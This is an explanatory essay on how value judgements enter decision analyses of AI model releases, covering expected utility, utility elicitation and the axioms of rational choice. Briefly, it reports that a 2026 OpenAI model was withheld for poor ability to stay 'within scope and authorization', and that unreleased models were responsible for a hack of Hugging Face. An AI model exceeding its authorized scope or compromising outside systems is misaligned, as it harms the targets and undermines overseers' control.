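# Value choices in decision analyses of AI model releases

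## Where do values enter a decision about releasing an AI model?

Decision analysis is a way of making hard choices by calculation. The analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, gives each outcome a probability and a number for how good or bad it would be, and computes which option comes out best. Businesses and public bodies have used the method since the late 1950s on questions such as which drugs to develop and where to bury radioactive waste. It also seems well suited to deciding whether to release a new AI model, and to whom, as developers now must. The probabilities in such an analysis are claims about the world that evidence can bear on, while the numbers for good and bad reflect what somebody cares about, which varies from person to person.

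The hard cases concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company thought the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use and for building into other products (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe arguments inside OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, including some about whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public.

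### The release options

A developer can release an AI model to different degrees, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use the system, or perhaps even knows that it exists. The second is staged release, in which the developer widens access over time. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms along the way. At the third and fourth levels, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through an app or website or connect their own software to it. At the fifth, the developer lets others download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). At the sixth, it publishes everything, including the training data.

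The main options in a release decision are to withhold the model, release it in a limited way, open it to everyone through the developer's servers, or let people download the weights. A limited release can restrict who uses the model or which functions are available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, gives the example of granting access to outside auditors and expert red-teamers, who probe a model for faults, before the general public.

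The developer gives up control at each step. When it runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, slow down heavy users and cut people off. The researcher Shevlane calls this structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts it with unrestricted release, which Seger and colleagues advise against for the most capable systems. Once people have the weights, they can disable the safety filters, and the developer has little chance of tracking what they do next. A limited release may also not stay limited, and an analyst who scores that option has to allow for this. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

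### Decision trees and expected utility

Analysts usually draw the choice as a tree. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, recalls his first published case, a medium-sized British manufacturer whose best-selling product brought in 70% of its revenue and had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months the board had rejected every proposal for a safer design. Phillips drew a tree with two opening branches, change the design or keep it. Further branches covered things nobody could yet know, such as when a new technology would threaten the product and how well a new version would sell. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new design and 30 for the old, each ending in a profit figure. The expected value of an option is the sum of its profit figures, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The new design had the higher expected value, and the board approved it at that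 meeting, although its members still disagreed about several of the inputs.

The figures at the ends of the branches can measure something other than money. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option has the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

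The theory behind decision analysis is older than decision trees. In work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher, treated probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms of consistency, numbers called utilities can represent those preferences. In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences. Ronald Howard of Stanford coined the name "decision analysis" in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard published an introductory textbook two years later. All of this theory concerns a single decision maker, which matters a good deal when the decision affects other people.

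### A worked example

Take a developer with a finished model and only two options, to release it to everyone or to withhold it. If it withholds, the score is 0. If it releases and nothing terrible happens, the score is 1. If the release leads to a disaster that would not otherwise occur, the score is −L. The probability of that disaster is p. Then:

Expected utility of release = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(1 + L)

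Withholding scores 0, so release is better whenever 1 − p(1 + L) is above 0, which means whenever

p < 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which the two options are equally good. The 0 and the 1 are only conventions, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. The value judgement is in L, the number of harmless releases whose combined benefit would match the loss from one disaster.

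Estimating a person's L requires separate methods, but suppose two evaluators have read the same safety tests and agree that p is 0.001, while one puts L at 100 and the other at 10,000. The middle row of the table gives the L at which a person with the same p would be indifferent.

| L | Break-even probability | Expected utility of release at p = 0.001 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.0099 | +0.899 | release |
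| 999 | 0.001 | 0 | neither |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about −9.0 | withhold |

More testing could still bring the two evaluators to the same choice, but only if it changed p roughly tenfold. Both would release only if p fell below about 0.0001, and both would withhold only if it rose above about 0.0099. Between those values, they would agree about the risk but still choose differently.

Factories face the same problem with lower stakes. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (Agosta and Horton, 2023) describes a production line that has to accept or reject widgets. Accepting a good widget gains 50, accepting a bad one loses 70, and rejecting either counts as 0. Dividing these values by 50 puts them on the release scale and makes L 1.4. The factory should accept a widget when the chance that it is bad is below 1/2.4, or about 42%. A statistical model can estimate that chance from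 measurements, but the 42% threshold depends only on the values assigned to the outcomes.

Agosta and Horton sort the contents of any decision model into choices, uncertainties and values. Software can learn from data how the uncertainties depend on one another, but they point out that whoever formulates the decision has to determine where the choices and values go. In the release example, someone had already decided a lot about the formulation before either evaluator named a value for L.

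### Which options make the list

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries out a method for checking whether decision makers understand what they are deciding. Its example is an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people and whose chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write product software. RobotCorp would be adopting a model rather than releasing one, but a release decision has the same structure. The company wants faster software development, which it could also get by training its engineers, outsourcing the work to a cheaper country or buying better conventional tools. It instead frames the question as whether it can safely deploy AI coding agents. That framing leaves the alternatives out of the decision tree, even though nobody has assigned them a low utility.

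The team then changed the question again because it could not make a convincing safety case for deployment as first framed. It widened the system under study to include more controls, and replaced the decision to deploy with one about whether to keep investing in controls and evidence, leaving deployment for a later meeting. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success of their method, and it seems sensible as engineering. But the change also replaced a choice that could hurt people with one that RobotCorp can reverse and whose main cost is money. Their records include the concern that this could be the start of a long, possibly infinite, series of similar decisions.

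The release example is just as sensitive to which options are considered. Suppose the developer could also delay release for a few months to add safeguards, which would reduce the benefit by a tenth and cut the risk of disaster to 1 in 20,000. For the evaluator with L = 10,000, the delayed release has an expected value of about +0.40, so this evaluator now favours it over withholding the model. For the evaluator with L = 100, its expected value is 0.895, slightly below the 0.899 for releasing today. The first evaluator's preferred choice changes even though neither evaluator has changed their values or their beliefs about the original release. Adding a limited release to the options can have a similar effect.

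A limited release requires its own value judgements, because somebody has to choose what to limit. Solaiman observes that ideas of appropriate output vary with religion, culture and personal belief. Sexual content, for example, may be acceptable in some cultures and still conflict with local law. Phillips credits the decision analyst Ralph Keeney with one remedy for a badly chosen set of options, which is to start with the objectives and work back to actions that might achieve them. This puts the value judgement at the start, where people can see it, but does not remove it. A developer who wants to get medical advice to people without doctors will list different options from one who wants to stay ahead of a competitor.

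### Which outcomes, and whose

The example gives release only two outcomes, one harmless and one disastrous, so it counts everything short of disaster as harmless. This is a big assumption, and the word "harmless" makes it easy to miss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that release brings a wave of fraud bad enough to outweigh the benefits, for an overall score of −2.5. In the original tree, that fraud falls under the harmless branch and scores +1. If it gets its own branch, the sum for the evaluator with L = 100 becomes 0.699 − 0.75 − 0.1, or about −0.15, so this evaluator, the keener of the two to release, now withholds the model.

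Analysts have no neutral list of harms to copy. Solaiman says that people have not explicitly defined harm for these systems, and that it might range from physical injury to the spread of stereotypes to lost opportunities for a group that lacks access. The last of these is a harm of withholding a model. The British manufacturer faced its decision because a product had nearly killed someone, but the payoffs in its decision tree were profits, and none of the uncertainties that Phillips lists is an injury to a user. An injury could still affect the payoffs indirectly, for example through lost sales. But if keeping the dangerous design had been more profitable, it would have been the best option under the same analysis.

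RobotCorp's safety requirements call for a very low risk of physical harm to its own employees and those of its customers, and they cap the financial damage from faulty code at $10 million. The team lists wider effects, such as a whole industry getting used to AI-written code in safety-critical products, in its register of things it only partly understands. There it wrote that the decision does not depend on these effects "within frame", and it deferred the matter to whoever examines the choice of frame. The register for the choice of frame has no entries. This was a trial, with a different team member handling each part and no real robots involved, so it would be unfair to make too much of the gap. But it shows how an analysis can omit a harm to outsiders without anyone deciding that outsiders don't matter.

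In the release example, L is the ratio of harm to benefit, and both depend on which people the evaluator counts. Suppose an evaluator who counts only people in the developer's home country gets L = 100. Counting everyone in the world doubles the benefit, because many foreigners would also use the model, but multiplies the harm by 40, because the disaster would fall mostly on places less able to cope with it. L becomes 100 × 40 / 2 = 2,000. With p still at 0.001, the expected utility of release drops from +0.899 to about −1.0.

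### How long, and compared with what

How an analysis treats time has a similar effect. Suppose the model's benefits last a year, until something better replaces it, while a disaster would do damage worth 100 in that year and in each of the 29 years after. An analysis that covers only the first year has L = 100 and favours release. One that covers all 30 years has L = 3,000 and favours withholding. But many analysts discount later years, which means giving them less weight. At a discount rate of 12% a year, L is about 900 and the 30-year analysis favours release. The discount rate looks like a technical setting, but it decides the result in this example.

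RobotCorp's central safety claim covered three months, but the harm from bad code lasts for the lifetime of the products that contain it. Suspending the AI agent would stop new code but would do nothing about robots already on factory floors. Barrett and colleagues left this remaining risk unresolved, noting that it did not affect the decision to invest but would matter to the decision to deploy.

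Finally, the number 0 was a convention, but it also stands for a particular state of the world. That state has to be specified, because p is the chance of a disaster that would not "otherwise" occur. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

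Suppose the 0.001 came from comparing release with deleting the model, and that keeping the model in-house would carry a 0.0006 chance of the same disaster. For the evaluator with L = 2,000, release still scores about −1.0, but withholding now scores −1.2 instead of 0, so release becomes the better option.

How dangerous a model is inside the company is a factual question, but choosing which alternative to compare its release with is partly a moral one. Someone who thinks the developer should not have trained the model may refuse to count the danger the developer created in-house as a reason for release, and some of the insiders in Mills's account do think companies should stop training new models entirely. The comparison with competitors raises the same problem. If a rival already sells a similar model, much of the risk and much of the benefit exist whatever this developer does, so an analyst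 who subtracts only the risk biases the analysis towards release.

The RobotCorp team listed what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment among the items its decision depended on, and recorded that it understood this "not at all". Under the method, the team then had to resolve the matter, find good grounds for relying on someone else's understanding, or not decide. In the release example, that quantity is the difference between 0 and 1, and both evaluators used it as the unit for measuring L.

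## Where do the utility numbers come from?

In the release example, one evaluator set L at 100 and the other at 10,000. Decision analysts infer utilities from a person's preferences by asking the person to choose between gambles, then calculating utilities that would account for the choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which such utilities exist.

### From preferences to numbers

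The theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Releasing a model is a lottery between a harmless release and a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four axioms, which in words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
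- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In the release example, some probability of disaster makes releasing exactly as good as withholding.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which of them the person prefers. Suppose a regulator will toss a coin and block any release if it lands heads. A person who preferred releasing to withholding before hearing about the coin should still prefer it, because heads leads to the same result either way.

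If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can construct it by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. Independence then lets the analyst replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how much the person likes the lottery. After the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best one equals the lottery's expected utility. The person prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of the best outcome.

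The theorem does not require anyone to do mental arithmetic. The numbers need not measure happiness, and the preferences can be selfish or generous. Philosophers dispute whether a reasonable person has to obey the axioms. But if a person does obey them, a few easy choices can determine what that person should choose in a harder case.

The 0 and 1 are again only conventions. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes none of the person's choices, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome is twice as good as another on such a scale. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however, because they are the same on every permitted scale. L, the ratio of harm to benefit, is one of these ratios.

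Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" describes a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry without the umbrella scores 10, carrying it scores 5 and getting wet scores 0, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The two evaluators in the release example also rank their three outcomes in the same order, but they disagree about how much better one outcome is than another.

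### Risk aversion as a curve

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. He thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper could not. He explained that each extra ducat matters less to a person who already has many. A graph of utility against wealth therefore rises more and more slowly.

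Suppose utility is the square root of a person's wealth. To a man who owns nothing else, the ticket is worth the same as 5,000 ducats for certain, so he would do better to sell it for 9,000. A man with a million ducats would value it at about 9,975. Both have the same utility function, but the rich man is on a flatter and straighter part of its curve.

The same curve can change a release decision. A developer worth $10 billion might gain $1 billion from a harmless release and lose $9 billion in a disaster. If its owners care only about expected money, L is 9 and they should release when p is below 10%. If their utility is the square root of what the company is worth, L is about 14 and the threshold drops to about 6.7%.

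If L comes from someone's choices between gambles, it already includes that person's attitude to risk. An analyst who then adds a safety margin because people dislike risk counts risk aversion twice.

### The standard gamble

The proof of the theorem also provides a method for measuring utility, which analysts call the standard gamble. They fix the best and worst outcomes and offer the person a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. They then vary the odds of the gamble until the person has no preference.

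Suppose an evaluator says she would withhold the model if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 and release it if the chance were 1 in 100,000. The analyst then asks about chances between these two. The evaluator would withhold at 1 in 100, release at 1 in 10,000, and be indifferent at 1 in 1,000. Withholding therefore has a utility of 0.999 on the scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 1,000 and subtracting 999 converts this to the release scale and puts the disaster at −999, so her L is 999.

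The method is very sensitive to her answer when the disaster is rare. If she would hesitate at any risk of disaster between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000, the utility of withholding lies between 0.998 and 0.9995. This narrow range of utilities puts L anywhere from 499 to 1,999.

Health economists often use the standard gamble to score states of health from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), so that they can compare treatments. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared it with another common method, the time trade-off. They asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. In the standard gamble, the students chose between living with the illness and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them at once. In the time trade-off, they chose how many of the 20 years they would give up to spend the rest in full health.

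If people followed the usual theory, the two methods would give the same score. For the mildest illness, the same people gave an average of 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.665 with the time trade-off. This difference matters for a number like L. If recovery from the illness counts as a gain of 1, the loss from death is 3 by the standard gamble and about 2 by the time trade-off.

Lipman and colleagues also measured how each student responded to losses, probabilities and extra years of life. The median student gave a loss twice the weight of an equal gain, and most students treated small probabilities as larger than they were. After the researchers corrected for these responses, the two scores fell to 0.506 and 0.492 and no longer differed significantly, and the loss from death came to about 1. The correction closed the gap only when it used each student's own responses directly. A gap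 of about 0.1 remained when the researchers used a standard formula for how people distort probabilities and value extra years. The answers were also noisy, and 29 of the 97 students in the final analysis scored a milder illness below a worse one at least once.

The evaluator with L = 999 may have the same habits. If she doubles the weight of losses, as the median student did, her corrected L is about 500. If she also distorts probabilities as the formula predicts for the median student, she treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster like 3 in 1,000, and her corrected L falls to about 166. These figures are only illustrative, since the experiment measured probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It is also unclear whether she should accept the correction. She may believe on reflection that losses matter more than gains, and Lipman and colleagues take no position on whether that is irrational.

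A more basic problem with using the standard gamble here is that its question is already the release decision. The evaluator said she would release the model if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 1,000. The analyst turned this into L = 999, and the formula for the break-even probability turns 999 back into 1 in 1,000. The analysis therefore gave her no new information, and if her answer was a guess, L is a guess too. For this reason, analysts usually break the outcomes into parts that are easier to judge, such as deaths and money, and calculate L from those.

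### Listing what matters

To break an outcome into parts, analysts first list the objectives. Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In a release decision, preventing deaths is a fundamental objective, while getting the model to refuse dangerous requests more often is a means to it. If both are on the list with separate weights, the analysis counts the same deaths twice.

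People often fail to think of all their objectives, and they may ask a language model for help. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested how well a model does this, using six published decision analyses on subjects including the evacuation of large buildings, military energy use and automated driving. For each analysis, they gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, a one-sentence request for objectives, then a detailed request that explained what makes a good list and told the model to leave out means objectives. They scored the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine criteria, and at least one author of each original analysis checked the scores.

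The model's objectives scored well individually, with medians of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole scored much worse, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Most lists had 20 objectives. Both lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to emergency responders, and the lists for automated driving included response time, which matters mainly because it affects safety.

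The detailed request raised only 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six. A worked guide to finding objectives, combined with an expert's critique of the first attempt, helped more. On a cybersecurity decision, the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 and the list shrank to six objectives. Keeney thought both lists of objectives for evacuating buildings were "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a serious analysis.

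These results need some caution. Simon and Siebert scored the lists themselves and judged completeness against the published lists. They saw the same general pattern in other models they tried, but every list they scored in the main comparison came from GPT-4o Mini, which is far behind the frontier models that developers now have to decide whether to release. The mistakes are still useful to know about, because a person drawing up a list can make them too.

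### Weights and ranges

The analyst then has to combine the listed objectives into one number. Keeney and Raiffa set out the standard way to do this, multi-attribute utility, in a 1976 book. Each objective gets a measure, such as dollars or deaths, and a range from the worst level to the best. The analyst scores each measure from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and assigns the measures weights that sum to 1. The analyst then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

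Adding up the utilities for different measures is valid only if the person does not care how the outcomes are combined. To test this, an analyst can offer two gambles. The first gives an even chance of a large benefit with many deaths or no benefit with no deaths. The second gives an even chance of a large benefit with no deaths or no benefit with many deaths. Both gambles give a 50% chance of the benefit and a 50% chance of the deaths, so a person whose utilities add up should be indifferent. Someone who particularly dreads many deaths with no benefit will prefer the first gamble, and the analyst then needs a formula with an extra term that depends on both outcomes together.

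Suppose adding weighted scores is good enough and there are two measures, an economic benefit of $0 to $100 billion and a death toll of 0 to 1,000. To find swing weights, the analyst asks the evaluator to imagine both at their worst, with no benefit and 1,000 deaths, and say which she would rather move to its best level. She chooses the death toll, so that swing gets 100 points. She then judges the swing from $0 to $100 billion worth about 43 points. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.7 for deaths and 0.3 for economic benefit.

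If utility is linear in both measures, these weights mean that one death lowers utility by 0.7/1,000, or 0.0007, and each $1 billion raises it by 0.3/100, or 0.003. One death therefore counts as much as about $233 million. If the analyst then widens the range because the disaster could kill 10,000 people, but keeps the weights, each death lowers utility by only 0.00007, which is equivalent to about $23 million. To keep the value of a death at $233 million, the analyst would have to raise the weight on deaths to about 0.96. A statement like "safety counts for 70% of our decision" therefore means very little unless the reader knows the range.

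The mistake throws L off by the same factor. Suppose a model's harmless release would bring $20 billion in benefits, while a disaster would kill 1,000 people and wipe out those benefits. At $233 million per death, L is about 11.7 and the break-even probability of disaster is about 8%. At $23 million, L is about 1.2 and the model would be worth releasing even at a 46% chance of disaster.

A redundant objective distorts the result in a similar way. If the analyst adds "prevent successful attacks" to the list and the evaluator gives it the same points as preventing deaths, those two objectives each get a weight of about 0.41 and the remaining one gets 0.18. If the deaths all come from attacks, the implied price of a death doubles to about $467 million, although the evaluator's views have not changed. Analysts also watch for splitting bias, people's tendency to give a concern more total weight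 when the list divides it into more items.

### The value of a statistical life

An analyst can compare the implied price of a death with the value of a statistical life, a figure that governments use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) defines this value by how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million.

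Economists estimate such amounts from, for example, the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs or what they spend on safer products. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists job choices and consumer purchases among the decisions in which safety is a significant factor. The department now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, having adjusted the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

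The evaluator with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore valued a death at about 16 times the official rate. She may believe that, or she may not have noticed the range. At the official rate, if a harmless release is worth $20 billion, L = 100 corresponds to a disaster that kills about 141,000 people, and L = 10,000 to one that kills about 14 million.

The value of a statistical life does not give a usable value for human extinction. At a round $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion. With a benefit of $20 billion, L would be 4 million and the break-even probability would be about 1 in 4 million. But the value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange for small risks, and it does not apply to large ones. A person who would accept $142 to take on a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not usually accept $14.2 million to die for certain. What people will pay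 also depends on what they have, and $80 quadrillion is several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

The multiplication also treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths, each of which leaves everyone else alive. If everyone dies, nobody is left to spend the money meant to offset the loss, and there are no later generations. How much those generations count, if at all, is a moral question that we can't answer by studying wages. For someone who thinks they count a great deal, $80 quadrillion could be much too low.

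### Large numbers, wording and refusals

Another approach is to ask people directly how bad a large disaster would be, but their answers barely change with its size. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood-protection projects. Half the projects were in Britain and half abroad, and they would save different numbers of lives. On average, participants allocated £13,175 to a British project that would save one person, £2,972 per person to one that would save five, and £721 per person to one that would save 32.

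In total, participants gave only about 75% more to save 32 people than to save one. The £100,000 limit explains part of this, because 32 times £13,175 would have been far above it. But five times £13,175 is about £66,000, well within the limit, and participants gave only about £15,000 to save five people. Only two or three of them used the full budget for any of these small projects. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but brain scans of the same people were consistent with this result. Their brain responses grew as they stood to lose more credits in a prize draw, but shrank as the number of British lives at risk went up.

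If an evaluator who reacts this way thinks each life matters equally, then by her own standards she will set L too low for a disaster that kills thousands. She can avoid this by multiplying a value per life by the number of deaths, unless the disaster is so large that the value per life no longer makes sense.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were equivalent to the first group's, but only 22% took the certain one. A question about a medical AI model could likewise describe its effects as lives saved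 or as deaths that still occur, and an analyst who uses only one wording will not find out whether the answer depends on it.

Two of the 99 students in the experiment by Lipman and colleagues would not give up any years of life for better health, so the procedure could not produce a score for them and the researchers left them out. Psychologists call something that a person refuses to trade for any amount of anything else a protected value. If an evaluator will not accept any chance of the disaster in return for the benefits of release, her break-even probability is zero, no finite L describes her preferences, and they violate the continuity axiom. She may also find her position hard to maintain, because a model kept inside the company can cause a disaster too. An analyst can still get an average by dropping people like her from the sample, but they may be the people who object most strongly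 to a release.

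## Can decision analysis be neutral about values?

An analyst who drops people from a sample because no finite L fits their answers has left some values out of the analysis. Many decision analysts still regard their method as neutral about values, and they can mean quite different things by it:

- The client decides what to want, and the analyst only works out what follows.
- Every reasonable set of values satisfies the axioms of the theory.
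- The way an analyst sets up a problem favours nobody.

People often run these claims together, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

### The case for neutrality

In 1957 Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. As Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*, he and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. They chose the objectives and decided how much each one mattered. A couple who cared more about staying in New York could have used the same method and chosen Columbia.

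In *Ethics, decision analysis, and public risk* (1984), Ralph Keeney concludes that an analysis of decisions that put the public at risk can be consistent with utilitarian, deontological, libertarian or egalitarian views. Utilitarianism judges acts by the total welfare they produce, while deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. But Keeney says that each particular analysis has numerous ethical implications embedded in it, so critics should examine the specific application rather than the method.

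Defenders also point out that people who decide by unaided judgement weigh good against bad too, but nobody else can see their weights. When an evaluator gave deaths a weight of 0.7, an analyst could work out that she was valuing each death at $233 million and ask whether she meant it. Raiffa and his colleagues similarly asked experts for each probability in more than one way, expected the answers to conflict, and used the conflicts to make the experts think harder.

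Some disagreements that seem to be about values turn out to be about facts once people explain them. Raiffa (1982), in *Policy Analysis*, describes two experts who trade off one measure of air quality against another at different rates. They may care equally about every illness involved and disagree only about how much illness each kind of pollution causes. Likewise, two evaluators of an AI model could weight its refusal rate on questions about viruses differently because only one of them thinks its answers would help an attacker.

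Ronald Howard calls decision analysis the most effective decision methodology yet advanced, but in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980) he warns analysts against becoming advocates and against taking part in analyses with repugnant ends. An analyst who refuses such work has judged the client's goals, but that judgement comes before the analysis. Anyone who took the job could work out the best release policy for a developer who cared only about profit, or for one who cared only about preventing deaths.

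The axioms determine whether every reasonable set of values will fit the method. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky write that axioms are "not God-given" and that mathematicians choose them partly with the real world in mind. They find transitivity self-evidently plausible, although most people occasionally violate it. Philosophers and economists have argued much more about the other three axioms.

### Options that a person cannot rank

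Completeness requires a person to rank any two options or find them equally good. Suppose a model would give millions of people cheap medical and legal advice, but would also make it easy for governments to monitor private conversations. An evaluator may be unable to say whether the advice is worth the loss of privacy. This is different from finding release and withholding equally good. If she found them equally good, any small improvement to release, such as reaching 1% more people, would make her prefer it. If she still cannot say which is better after the improvement, she did not find the options equally good.

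The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. In Chang's view, a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to something that one option offers, which gives her a reason she did not have before. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's idea to the design of AI systems and conclude that purely quantitative thresholds cannot determine hard choices.

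If the evaluator commits herself to privacy halfway through an interview, the L that the analyst writes down describes a preference that did not exist when the interview began. Asking an AI model for help would not avoid this problem. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI can help people commit to one of two options that are on a par, but cannot make the options' values determine a rational choice if they did not already do so.

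A developer must either release a model or withhold it, but choosing one option does not mean preferring it. The usual reply, that the developer will end up acting as if it had ranked the options, therefore does not show that it has a ranking. A better reply is that gaps in a ranking can leave an evaluator worse off by her own standards. Suppose she cannot rank a release plan against withholding. She might give up the plan for withholding, then give up withholding for a slightly worse version of the plan. She had no objection to either swap, but she has ended up with something she considers worse than the original plan. She can prevent this without a complete ranking by remembering what she gave up.

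Analysts can also drop the completeness axiom, as the economist Robert Aumann did in a version of utility theory published in 1962. One way to do this is to use a range of values for L. If the evaluator will say only that L is between 50 and 5,000, her break-even probability is between about 0.0002 and 0.02. She should release at p = 0.0001 and withhold at p = 0.05, but the analysis gives no answer at p = 0.001. The lack of an answer may reflect her values accurately, but many clients hire an analyst to get one.

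### Refusing any chance of extinction

Some people believe that no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction. An evaluator who holds this view has no finite L, because her preferences violate continuity.

A weaker view, easily confused with hers, does fit the axioms. Suppose extinction scores −1,000, and the best model anyone could build would bring only ten times the benefit of the model in the release example. Releasing that model is worthwhile only if p is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Someone with these utilities can truthfully say that no benefit would justify a 1% chance of extinction, but would accept a smaller chance.

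Howard applies a similar idea to individual deaths. In a 1980 paper included in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), he imagines offering someone money to swallow a black pill that might kill them at once, such as $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. His model has a maximum acceptable probability of death, above which no payment is enough. The editors' preface says that a life may be infinitely valuable in a moral sense, but that a person can still rationally take on extra risks to it.

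Someone who refuses to accept any chance of extinction can answer that people may gamble with their own lives but not with everyone's. She faces a harder problem if withholding the model also carries some risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in a million if the developer releases the model, and higher by 1 in a trillion if it does not. Because she won't trade extinction risk against anything else, her view requires release however much other harm the model would do, even though nobody could measure the difference in risk.

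A decision maker could ignore any risk below some limit, such as 1 in a million. But then she would approve a thousand releases that each carried a risk of 1 in 2 million, for a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000.

In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1976), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe says that views with thresholds like these are common. He thinks that most people would not give up their right to breathe, below a certain point, for even limitless rights to pollute, and that an adequate analysis would have to allow for this. Doing so is mathematically possible. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, the remaining axioms give each outcome a list of utilities, in which later numbers matter only if the earlier ones are tied. An analyst could put extinction first on the list and everything else after it.

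The strict view can be expressed coherently in mathematics, though not with a single L. The examples with tiny probabilities are good reasons to doubt it, but they are moral arguments about extinction. An analyst who simply assumes continuity rejects the strict view without giving those arguments.

### Caring about the worst case

Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais made the best-known case against independence in 1953. In a dollar version of his problem, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and you choose between A and B, then separately between C and D.

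| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

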